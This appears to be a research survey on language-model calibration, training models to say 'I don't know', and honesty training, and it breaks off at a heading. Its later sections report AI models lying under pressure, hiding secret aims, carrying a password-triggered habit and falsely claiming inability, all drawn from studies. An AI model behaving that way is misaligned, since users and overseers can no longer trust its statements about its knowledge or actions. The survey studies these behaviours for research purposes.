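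The theory predicts that base models will be calibrated when they can anticipate their own answers, whether or not those answers are right. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on trivia, obscure facts and maths, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. More accurate base models were no better calibrated. This helps explain why Khalil and Mourad could use the share of sampled answers that matched to decide when their system should give no answer.

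Step-by-step reasoning broke calibration on maths even in base models. The theory predicts this, because a model usually can't tell what its final answer will be before it has done the working. The base models became underconfident on school maths problems, where their most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the others. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small adapters to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions the adapters predicted best were also the best calibrated.

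The theory does not guarantee good calibration in models tuned with preferences or rewards, because this training no longer optimizes for accurate probabilities. Many of these models were overconfident in the tests. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed fairly well calibrated, while a version with added preference training was significantly worse.

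Supervised fine-tuning did more harm in another study. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the Tan and colleagues who trained models on made-up codes) tested Olmo 2 7B on TriviaQA after three training stages, using the average probability of an answer's tokens as its confidence. Calibration error was 16.3 points after supervised fine-tuning, 19.6 after preference training and 21.2 after reinforcement learning, all worse than the base model. The two studies measured confidence differently, so they don't directly contradict each other, but preference training is probably not the only cause of worse calibration.

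### Six pairs of models on MMLU

Nearly all earlier tests had given tuned models a chat prompt, so the format might have caused the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by testing six tuned models with and without the chat template, along with their base versions. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B:

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
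| Base | 73.0% | 10.3 points | 0.142 |
| Tuned, no template | 74.4% | 22.3 points | 0.226 |
| Tuned, chat template | 74.5% | 24.5 points | 0.245 |

Across the six pairs, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. The template added 1.1 points of accuracy and another 2.7 points of calibration error. Most of the damage to calibration therefore came from the change in weights. The total rise in calibration error was about 5 points for Llama 3.1 70B but 36 points for Gemma 3 4B.

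In chat, Gemma 3 27B's calibration error almost equals the share of questions it got wrong (25.5%), as you would expect if it gave nearly 100% confidence to nearly every answer it chose. The paper describes scoring the confidence in all four options, but the figures fit scoring only the chosen option much better. With all four scored, a model that always put 100% on one option would have a calibration error of only about 13 points at this accuracy.

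In most other tests, tuning also harms calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found more overconfidence after tuning in every language it tested, including languages unlikely to appear in the tuning data. The main exception is *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), in which models sorted requests by what the user wanted. Tuning made calibration worse in five of eight model pairs and better in three. For Qwen2.5-3B, it reduced calibration error from 22.0 to 8.5 points. The paper warns that its confidence measure depends on the length of the category names, but the results suggest that the damage isn't inevitable.

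### Trusting an answer because of who gave it

Kadavath and colleagues noticed that models tend to find their own answers more plausible. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested how much this depends on the chat format. They showed tuned models an MMLU question with one of its four options as the answer, in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

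Models were more confident in an answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn rather than the user's. The average difference was 15.8 points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 18.1 when the model stated a percentage, and 26.8 when it chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2 and on open questions. You would expect the opposite from sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

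They suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as one it must have had good reason to give. This is usually reasonable, since a model tends to write answers it finds probable. But the researchers had inserted these answers themselves, and three of every four were wrong. The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but the average total was between about 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the assistant's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

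This suggests an easy fix: copying the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tried this on MMLU, calibration error fell by an average of 9.8 to 26.1 points, depending on how they asked. However, any change that lowers confidence in every answer will reduce calibration error when most of the answers are wrong. They generally saw no clear difference in the effect between right and wrong answers, so the method may do more to reduce inflated confidence than to help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. In the percentage test, the wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", which could account for some of the effect there.

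### More answers, and less warning when they are wrong

If a model is calibrated, you can accept its confident answers and check the rest. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on about 22,000 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, including many about obscure subjects. They compared five base models with their tuned versions and counted the wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence. The tuned versions gave 10 to 35 times as many of these answers as their base models.

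Suppose a program accepts every answer above that threshold and sends the rest to a person. With the base version of Qwen3 8B, it would accept 1,935 answers, of which 2.6% would be wrong. With the tuned version, it would accept 6,908, of which 25.6% would be wrong. The program would get many more correct answers without human help, but a high score would no longer mean an answer was safe to use. The tuned models were also 8 to 11 points less accurate overall in this test, so they had no accuracy gain, like the one seen on MMLU, to compensate for the less reliable scores.

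Huang and colleagues conclude that changes in the weights account for most of the confident errors, but their own counts don't support this well. The base Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors. The tuned model made 108 with the same completion prompt and 637 with the chat template, so the template accounted for most of the increase. It accounted for about half of the increase in Mistral 7B and about two thirds in Qwen3 8B. Some of the template's effect could come from measuring confidence as an average over all the tokens in an answer. A chat model that repeats part of the question writes many predictable words, which raise the average even if the model is unsure of the name it gives.

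After instruction tuning, a model's confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones less well, at least when confidence is measured from repeated samples. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, drew 12 answers per question from Llama 2 7B and its chat version, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers varied. On TriviaQA, AUROC was 87.5% for the base model and 79.2% for the chat model. With a similar method, Huang and colleagues report a larger drop, from 78% to 51%. When they asked again about questions that had produced confident errors, the tuned models gave the same wrong answer in 68% of cases.

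This doesn't prove that the model has lost the information. If tuning makes answers less varied, many questions will produce the same answer 12 times in a row, and sampling can't distinguish a 99% probability from a 99.99% one. Cox and colleagues closed about half of the gap by drawing the same number of samples from six different phrasings of each question. This hardly helped the base model, which suggests that the chat model's answers depended more on the question's wording.

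### Using the base model to correct the tuned one

Given enough questions with known answers, a developer can choose the temperature that best matches the model's confidence to its accuracy. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predict a separate temperature for each token. But known answers are hard to get in fields such as medicine, so several newer methods use the base model's confidence as the target instead.

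The simplest way to correct a tuned model's confidence using its base model is to pick the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this makes the tuned model underconfident. Suppose the base model gives 60% to option A and 20% to B, while the tuned model correctly picks B. The base model's 20% reflects its own preference for A, so it is a poor guide to how often the tuned model is right when it picks B. Luo and colleagues therefore fit the temperature only on questions where both models choose the same option.

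This reduced the calibration error of the tuned Gemma 3 12B on MMLU from 23.7 to 8.6 points, slightly better than the 9.8 points achieved with known answers. A different model's base version can also work. The base version of Gemma 3 12B reduced GPT-4o's calibration error on medical exam questions from 21.2 to 7.0 points. *SupportCal* (2026) builds on this idea by using other pretrained models to set each question's weight.

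BaseCal also works on open questions. The tuned model writes an answer, and the base model assigns a probability to each token in it. For Llama 3.1 8B, this cut calibration error on TriviaQA from 17.3 to 3.1 points. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the error fell only from 45.3 to 24.6 points, so the base model's probabilities are far from a perfect measure of whether another model's answers are correct.

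Running two models takes a lot of compute, so Tan and colleagues also trained a simple linear map from the tuned model's final internal states to the base model's, without using labels for which answers were correct. It worked nearly as well, with a calibration error of 3.9 points on TriviaQA, and it also worked on questions from datasets it hadn't trained on. A map this simple could hardly store the base model's confidence in thousands of unseen answers, so most of that information must still have been in the tuned model's internal states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) provides similar evidence. In all three model families tested, directions in the base model's internal states that controlled how much confidence it stated also controlled stated confidence in the tuned version.

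Developers can also try to prevent the damage. Some preference training widens the gap between the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses without limit. Huang and colleagues capped this gap when the model was uncertain, which reduced confident errors in Mistral 7B by up to 35% compared with the standard method. That removed 850 errors but left roughly 1,560, while the base model made only 97 in the main test.

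Most of these repairs correct a number that chatbot users never see. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), models still preferred confident phrases to hesitant ones even at the highest temperature setting. The paper also found a likely cause in preference training. An open reward model gave plainly worded answers an average score of 4.0 and answers that expressed doubt an average of −1.9.

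## How should a model be trained to say when it does not know?

Preference training can discourage a model from expressing doubt, but the problem may start earlier, in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose an example response says that a musician was born in Leeds, and the model doesn't know the musician's birthplace. Training makes "Leeds" more probable after a question the model can't answer. The model may learn the fact, or it may learn to name a plausible city whenever it doesn't know. To teach it to decline instead, a developer has to find out which questions it can't answer, and the result depends on which model the developer tests and how.

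### Training on facts the model lacks

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on a base version of Google's PaLM 2. They asked it factual questions using ten different few-shot prompts. For each prompt they took one top answer, written by always choosing the most probable token, and 16 random samples. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

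| Group | How the model answers | Example | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highly known | Top answer always right | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Top answer sometimes right | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Top answer never right, but some samples are | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

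Next they fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size that contained different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned few of them, and they had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all and had become worse at other questions. When every training fact was unknown, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training data fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes.

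A simple formula fitted most of the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U,

where K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the dataset. If half the dataset is unknown facts and the model learns them all, it loses about 4 points. Accuracy also fell on types of question that weren't in the training data, so learning where places are could make the model worse at naming founders. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to answer without knowledge.

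They tested only one model, but *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* later found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, with a drop of about 15 points in the main experiment. It offers a different explanation, that new facts interfere with similar old ones. The researchers taught a model which countries invented places belonged to. Some places had names like "Bergadena", assembled from pieces of real city names, and others had random codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". A million city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by no more than 4. If the training simply taught the model to guess, both kinds should have done equal harm.

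Their account is that learning "Bergadena is in Greece" also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, by an amount proportional to

η · ρ,

where η is the learning rate and ρ measures how similar the model's internal representations of the two places are. A random code resembles no real city, so ρ is small. The researchers greatly reduced the damage by saving a copy of the model early in training and penalising later predictions that strayed from the copy's. Accuracy on old facts then fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new ones.

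This is good evidence about how a model loses facts it knew, but weaker evidence against learned guessing, because the test questions covered only facts the model had reliably known. A model could easily lose old facts through interference and also learn to guess when it has no answer.

### What the model falls back on

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that fine-tuning teaches a model one fallback for all the questions it can't answer, which is whatever response gives the lowest average loss across the unfamiliar training examples.

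To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on two datasets of multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In one, the correct options were spread evenly over A to D. In the other, the correct option for every unfamiliar question was B or C. As new questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached an even split over all four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

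If the fallback comes from the training data, a developer can choose it. Kang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on trivia questions, with "I don't know" as the response to every unfamiliar one. This copy gave that response more often the less familiar a new question was. They trained another copy with just as many "I don't know" responses, but assigned them regardless of familiarity, and it declined easy and hard questions at about the same rate. Including many refusals in the training data is therefore not enough, because they have to be attached to questions the model is unfamiliar with.

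Gekhman and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The model had previously answered every test question and got 43.0% right. After the change, it answered 58.7% of them and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong ones fell from 57% to about 22%. Training for longer also stopped lowering accuracy on the questions the model answered.

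### Building the training data

Most methods for teaching a model to abstain begin by asking it many questions with known answers. They mark those it answers correctly as known and train it to decline or express doubt on the rest.

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked base models each question once. If the model's answer matched the reference, they added "I am sure" to the correct answer in the training data. Otherwise, they added "I am unsure". The unsure examples also contain the correct answer, so this version still teaches the model facts it may not know. They also tried replacing the answer in these examples with an expression of uncertainty.

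The models trained with the warnings refused 87–99% of questions that had a false premise or an invented concept, compared with at most 35% for models with ordinary fine-tuning. But a model may be able to spot such questions from their wording, which it can't do with a question about an obscure but real lake. Results were less consistent on answerable questions, where Zhang and colleagues scored how well each model's confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones. On unfamiliar topics in one dataset, training with the warnings raised LLaMA-13B's score from 64.1 to 77.3 but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 78.1 to 74.6.

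They also tried identifying uncertain questions without checking the answers, by asking each question ten times and marking the half with the most varied answers as uncertain. This gave better rankings in 8 of 12 comparisons. However, the method always marks half the questions as uncertain, whether the model knows nearly all of the answers or nearly none.

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) also draws ten answers to each question, but checks whether they are right. In its simplest version, a question counts as known if at least one of the ten answers is right, and the model learns to decline the other questions. The trained model declined 47.7% of the questions it couldn't answer and 9.9% of those it could. Another version trained the model on the share of right answers, so that a question it got right three times in ten was treated differently from one it always got right. This model declined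 67.7% of the questions it couldn't answer and 15.9% of those it could.

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) has no cut-off between known and unknown. It defines a model's ability on a question q as its expected accuracy over all the responses r it might give:

A(q) = Σ p(r | q) · correct(r),

where correct(r) is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one. In practice, this is the share of right answers in a set of samples. The model learns to state that figure before it answers, so if 3 of 10 samples name the Boardwalk as the venue of Oasis's first gig, the target is 30%. This keeps information that a yes-or-no label would throw away.

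### When guessing pays

Good labels won't help much if later training rewards guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model therefore scores higher on average by guessing than by declining to answer, even if its guess has only a 1% chance of being right. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and developers use scores like these to choose between models.

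Kalai and colleagues also argue that base models guess for a different reason. A base model learns to produce text like its training data, where some birthdays appear only once. Birthdays follow no pattern the model could learn, so it can't reliably tell the right date from other plausible ones. Under simplified assumptions, they prove that a calibrated base model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Post-training is the natural place to correct this, but the usual scoring discourages doing so.

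Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and state the charge in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering then earns on average

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−3) = 4p − 3,

which is positive only if p is above 75%. A model that is 60% likely to be right loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% likely gains 0.6. For a penalty of L points, the break-even confidence is L/(1 + L). (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which is a misprint, since its own formula gives 3.)

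A follow-up by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using obscure factual questions. The models declined more often as the stated stakes rose, but not nearly often enough. With stakes equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

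The follow-up also shows how ordinary scoring discourages a fix. Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, which would make it look worse on most leaderboards. Under scoring that subtracts one point for a wrong answer, the same change raised its average score from 0.43 to 0.52.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks usually creates the same incentive to guess, because a wrong answer and a refusal both earn nothing. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) cites a benchmark study in which reasoning training lowered abstention by an average of 24%, though the study compared only two pairs of models.

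### Rewarding hesitation

Developers can penalize wrong answers in training as well as in tests. Kang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, giving it 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining also scored −3, but increasingly declined to answer them when declining scored 0.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, developed this into a method called Reinforced Hesitation. The model earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer, so it should answer only when its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). They first tested whether prompting alone was enough by telling 11 frontier models about penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models still typically declined less than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong.

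Training worked much better. On logic puzzles, a small Qwen model trained with no penalty for wrong answers got about 15% wrong and almost never declined. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, it got less than 2% wrong, declining 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything, probably because answering lost points on average early in training, and once the model always declined, it never received the rewards that some answers would have earned. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point declined 97% of the easy puzzles, before falling back to about 10%.

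The downsides are easier to see on competition maths problems, for which Mohamadi and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model. The last two columns, calculated from their results, show the average score per 100 problems if each wrong answer loses 1 or 10 points.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at cost 1 | Score at cost 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none | 77 | −25 |
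| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | About 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half the wrong answers and reduced right answers by only one point. Raising the penalty to 10 removed another 3.5 points of wrong answers but also about 25 points of right ones, or about seven right answers lost for every wrong one avoided. That could be acceptable for drug doses, but hardly for trivia questions. The same trade-off appeared on medical questions.

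Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model and stated the penalty in each prompt, which would be more convenient than training a separate model for each penalty. The share of problems this model declined varied by only 8 points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids choosing a penalty by having the model state its confidence, c, along with its answer. The reward combines correctness with a Brier score. In its simplest form, with y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

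y − (c − y)².

If the model's true chance of being right is p, its average reward is highest, at p², when it states c = p. The reward therefore encourages the model both to be right more often and to report its chances accurately, and each user can decide how much confidence is enough. In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison on maths, however, Reinforced Hesitation scored better than a method of this kind whenever wrong answers were penalised.

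A model can sometimes correctly answer a question it has declined. When Mohamadi and colleagues kept repeating each puzzle that the penalty-1 model declined, for up to 64 attempts in total, its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Its share of wrong answers also rose, but by much less.

### Known to which model?

All these methods label a question known or unknown by what a particular model outputs for a particular prompt, which is a problem when base and tuned models differ. The following argument is inferred from the results above, and none of these studies tested it.

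Gekhman and colleagues, Kang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all put their questions to base models. A developer who wants to make an existing chatbot more honest would be more likely to question the chatbot itself. Of the 100 areas, the base version of Gemma 3 27B got 88 right, and the tuned version got 59 right in chat. Labels based on the tuned model's answers would mark 41 areas as unknown. But the base model got only 12 areas wrong, so it got at least 29 of those 41 right. More than two thirds of the "I don't know" examples would therefore concern facts that the base model can still produce.

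These labels aren't exactly wrong for the tuned model as it stands, since declining is better than giving a false area, as it would have done. But training on them also affects how the model answers other questions. Kang and colleagues found that a model applies its fallback to new questions that resemble the unfamiliar training examples. If many of those examples are facts that the model has stored but has trouble recalling, it may learn to decline questions about other facts of this kind, including some that it could have recalled with a better prompt or some reasoning. Its error rate would fall, and the developer could easily assume that the model had never learned the facts it declined to give.

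A single chat answer makes this worse, since it may be wrong by chance, or a strict grader may reject its format. If a developer had labeled the trivia answers that Llama 3.1 8B seemed to lose after its medical training as unknown, the model would have learned to decline hundreds of questions that it could answer with a few solved examples in the prompt.

Reinforced Hesitation doesn't need labels in advance, but it has the same weakness. Suppose a base model gives the right area of a lake 60% of the time and tuning has cut this to 20%. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering scores better than declining only if the model is right more than 50% of the time, so the tuned model learns to decline a question that its base model should answer.

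One precaution is to question both models and leave a fact out of the "I don't know" examples if the base model recalls it reliably. The developer could also train the tuned model on the correct answer. Gekhman and colleagues offer some support for this, since training on maybe-known facts instead of highly known ones raised accuracy on other maybe-known facts from 60.1% to 69.9%. But if tuning has erased the fact, training on the answer teaches the model something new, and with enough repetition that can damage its recall of other facts.

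### When a right answer is luck

Relying on the base model carries the opposite risk. If it gives enough varied answers, one may be right by chance, and the developer will then mark as known a fact that neither model has stored.

In the Scott McGrew example, the base model's top answers included film director and actor, and its random samples included musician and journalist. McGrew is a journalist, so the fact counts as weakly known. But a program that listed common jobs at random would soon have produced "journalist" too.

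The weakly known group probably mixes real traces of knowledge with lucky guesses. When Gekhman and colleagues trained a model for 50 passes on only weakly known facts, its accuracy on highly known facts was 73.5%, compared with 97.5% after training on maybe-known facts and 55.8% after training on unknown ones. Labeling a fact as known because of a single correct sampled answer would therefore bring back some of the mismatch that the labels should prevent.

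A stricter rule counts fewer lucky guesses as knowledge, but it also misses more of what the model knows. The table below shows the calculated chances that a lake's area is marked as known under three rules. The guesser knows only a lake's rough size and, as in the earlier example, has about a 4% chance of guessing close enough on each attempt.

| Rule for "known" | Guesser | Model right 20% of the time | Model right 50% of the time |
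| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One answer, and it is right | 4% | 20% | 50% |
| At least 1 of 10 right | 36% | 89% | Over 99% |
| At least 3 of 10 right | 1% | 32% | 95% |

The simplest version of *Alignment for Honesty* uses the lenient rule in the middle row, which would count the guesser as knowing more than a third of the lakes. Requiring three right answers would nearly eliminate this error, but it would also mark as unknown two thirds of the facts that a model gets right 20% of the time.

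Counting right answers can't fully separate knowledge from guessing, because some answers are easier to guess than others. Three right answers in ten are strong evidence of knowledge when the question asks for a birthday, but weak evidence when it asks for a common job. A developer could estimate the guessing rate for each type of question, for example by checking how often the base model says "journalist" for people with other jobs. If it says "journalist" far more often for McGrew, it probably knows something about McGrew.

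## Does honesty training bring out knowledge that a tuned model withholds?

Honesty training can bring out withheld knowledge if earlier training taught the model not to state facts it can recall. The clearest case is the Chinese models that censor political subjects. After honesty training on unrelated material, two of them stated more true facts about those subjects. But training on ordinary chat data sometimes helped too, and these results don't show that honesty training would help a model recall obscure facts, such as the area of a little-known lake.

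### Unable or unwilling

If a model is asked where Oasis first played, teaching it to say "I don't know" makes it more honest if it can't recall the Boardwalk club, but less honest if it can and its training has made it withhold the name. A model can withhold an answer in this sense without planning to deceive.

You can't tell these cases apart by asking the model. *Won't vs. Can't* (2025), on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, reports that Claude models sometimes claimed they couldn't do a harmful version of a task they could otherwise perform, instead of refusing.

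Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define honesty separately from accuracy. They compare what a model states under pressure (S) with its belief (B), meaning what it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie, and compare that belief with the truth (T):

- The model is inaccurate if B ≠ T.
- The model lies if S ≠ B and it intends someone to believe S.

One test item is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate such a fact, for instance in a press statement. The researchers also ask about the fact three times in neutral terms, and another model extracts the claim from each response. If the neutral answers disagree, they record the model as having no belief.

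Suppose a lake covers 536 square kilometres. A model that says 536 when asked plainly but writes 900 in a tourist brochure is accurate but lying, and honesty training should correct the brochure. The training wouldn't push a model that always says 620, even in the brochure, to change its answer, because that model is being honest about a figure it has wrong.

Honesty and accuracy also followed different trends in real models. Across 27 models released up to early 2025, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Those models are old now, and *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* notes that there are reported results for only a few newer ones.

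MASK isn't designed to detect every kind of withholding. Its honesty score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, and evasions don't count as lies, so a model that never answered would score 100%. It also tests for lies that the prompt encourages. If training has made a model give the same false answer even to neutral questions, MASK would count that answer as the model's belief. Researchers would then need other evidence that the model can recall the truth.

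### Censored subjects

Casademunt and colleagues found that their Qwen3 models sometimes answered correctly on subjects they usually misrepresented, which is evidence that the models had the knowledge. The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 test questions on 12 subjects, including Tibet, Falun Gong and the Great Leap Forward. They kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used 10 to choose settings and tested the models on the other 90. This selection favoured questions that drew false answers over ones that the model always refused.

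For reference answers, the researchers collected more than 1,500 facts from GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these subjects, and had another model check them. The facts about symbols used to remember the Tiananmen Square protests included candles and the Goddess of Democracy statue. The censored models then answered each question ten times, and a grader gave each response an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. In MASK's terms, this score measures accuracy, and it indicates honesty only to the extent that the models already know the facts.

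Three aids worked most reliably:

- **No chat template.** The model continued a plain-text transcript in which a "Chinese AI" had evaded the question and an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer it.
- **Solved examples.** The prompt included 16 questions from TruthfulQA, with correct answers that the same censored model had written.
- **Honesty fine-tuning.** The training data consisted of conversations in which the assistant gave a reply, sometimes a deceptive one, and the user asked whether it had been fully honest. The researchers trained the model only on the truthful response to that last question.

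| Model | Normal chat | No chat template | Solved examples | Honesty fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.8 | 62.9 | 66.1 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 17.2 | 34.8 | 25.8 | 40.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.3 | 82.6 | 76.9 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 27.1 | 75.6 | 50.5 | Not tested |

For comparison, GPT-4.1 mini scored 94.0. Honesty fine-tuning helped the smaller Qwen3 model most, raising its score by 23 points. It added only 9 points for Qwen3-32B, which did much better with solved examples. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the smaller model may be more heavily censored or just less capable. They didn't fine-tune the frontier models, which were too large, so the largest gains in the table all come from prompts.

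They also pooled each model's ten responses and counted a fact as stated if the responses stated it more often than they contradicted it. By this measure, honesty fine-tuning raised the smaller model's share of stated facts from 26.5% to 73.2%, though the model still contradicted another 20.2%. The training data was unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model must have stored most of these facts already. It might have guessed some details, such as that people light candles, but could hardly have guessed others, such as the name of the statue.

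Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering made almost no difference to its honesty score (42.1 with reasoning, 42.8 without). Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning often helps when a model has trouble recalling a fact, so the lack of improvement also suggests that the model is withholding what it knows. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the censorship training may have affected the reasoning too.

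### More honest, or just less censored?

Casademunt and colleagues doubt that all of these gains come from honesty. Their solved examples were truthful answers, but random chat exchanges unrelated to truthfulness also raised the score noticeably. They suggest that the model may censor less once its context is full of earlier conversation. More generally, they think some of the best methods work by making it harder for the model to hide information.

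Fine-tuning raises the same doubt, because training on Alpaca, a standard set of instructions and responses, also made the models more truthful. The Alpaca training might have undone some of the censorship training, or ordinary instruction data might itself encourage honesty.

As a control, the researchers kept the Alpaca questions but had DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, write new answers. The paper's main text reports that training on these answers lowered honesty scores, while its appendix describes the results as similar to those without the extra training. Either way, the benefit disappeared, so further training isn't enough by itself, and it matters who wrote the answers. The original Alpaca answers may have moved the models towards less censored views without making them more honest in general.

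Honesty data still did better than ordinary chat data, which suggests that its content helps. But the researchers compared the datasets on only the ten development questions and picked the best one, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain.

A later experiment gives more reason for doubt. In *Models Don't Seem to Be Dishonest in the Way Humans Are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had Qwen 2.5 32B guess the gender of blog authors from their writing. They trained four copies of the model, some on its reasoning with correct answers and others on its reasoning with wrong ones, then asked them the same 90 questions about censored subjects. All four used the Chinese government's framing about 14 percentage points less than the original model, whether they were trained on correct or wrong answers. Africa and Pfau attribute this mainly to further training.

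Most of the wrong answers may have been mistakes, so training on them needn't teach a model to lie. Africa and Pfau also picked out 34 persuasive wrong answers to blog posts for which a classifier reading the model's internal activity identified the right gender 74% of the time. Only training on these answers made the model use more official framing. With so few examples, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that training affects honesty more when the training answers contradict what the model knows.

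### Models trained to lie and models trained to confess

Anthropic tested honesty training on models that it had deliberately made dishonest. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), Wang, Treutlein and colleagues used five test settings that differed from the honesty training data. In three of the settings, the models had been trained to lie, for instance about a particular fact. In one of the honesty training examples, an assistant told to play down car faults tells a driver that grinding brakes can wait, then admits this was dishonest when the driver asks. Fine-tuning on such examples raised the average rate of honest responses from 27% to 52%.

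When a model starts telling the truth about a fact that the honesty data never mentioned, it must have kept the fact while it was lying. The 48% of responses that stayed dishonest are harder to interpret, because training a model to say something false may also change what it believes. A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively. Most showed only limited evidence of holding the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. If training also changed what some of Anthropic's models believed, honesty training would not bring back their original answers.

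Researchers also train models to report their own misconduct. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which the assistant answers a school-level question, wrongly half the time, and then truthfully says whether its answer was right. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret aim in its instructions, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though these cost far more. Before the training, the model always denied having a secret aim. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted having one and revealed 28–100% of the details, depending on the task. This is a large gain in honesty, but it shows almost nothing about factual knowledge, because the aim was in the prompt and the model didn't have to recall it from its weights. The model's scores on three difficult tests of science, maths and expert knowledge didn't change significantly.

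*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small set of extra weights to make models describe habits they picked up in fine-tuning, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. A model can describe such a habit without recalling any more facts about the world.

One of Li and colleagues' controls is relevant to factual questions, though. It used hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training the model to call that answer false mostly removed the improvement in honesty, while training it to call the answer true, as it apparently believed, restored much of it. So honesty labels seem to work best when they match what the model believes. If a tuned model sincerely gives 620 as the area of a lake, an answer key that says 536 may be a poor source of honesty labels, even though it is the right source for measuring accuracy.

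### From censored subjects to lake areas

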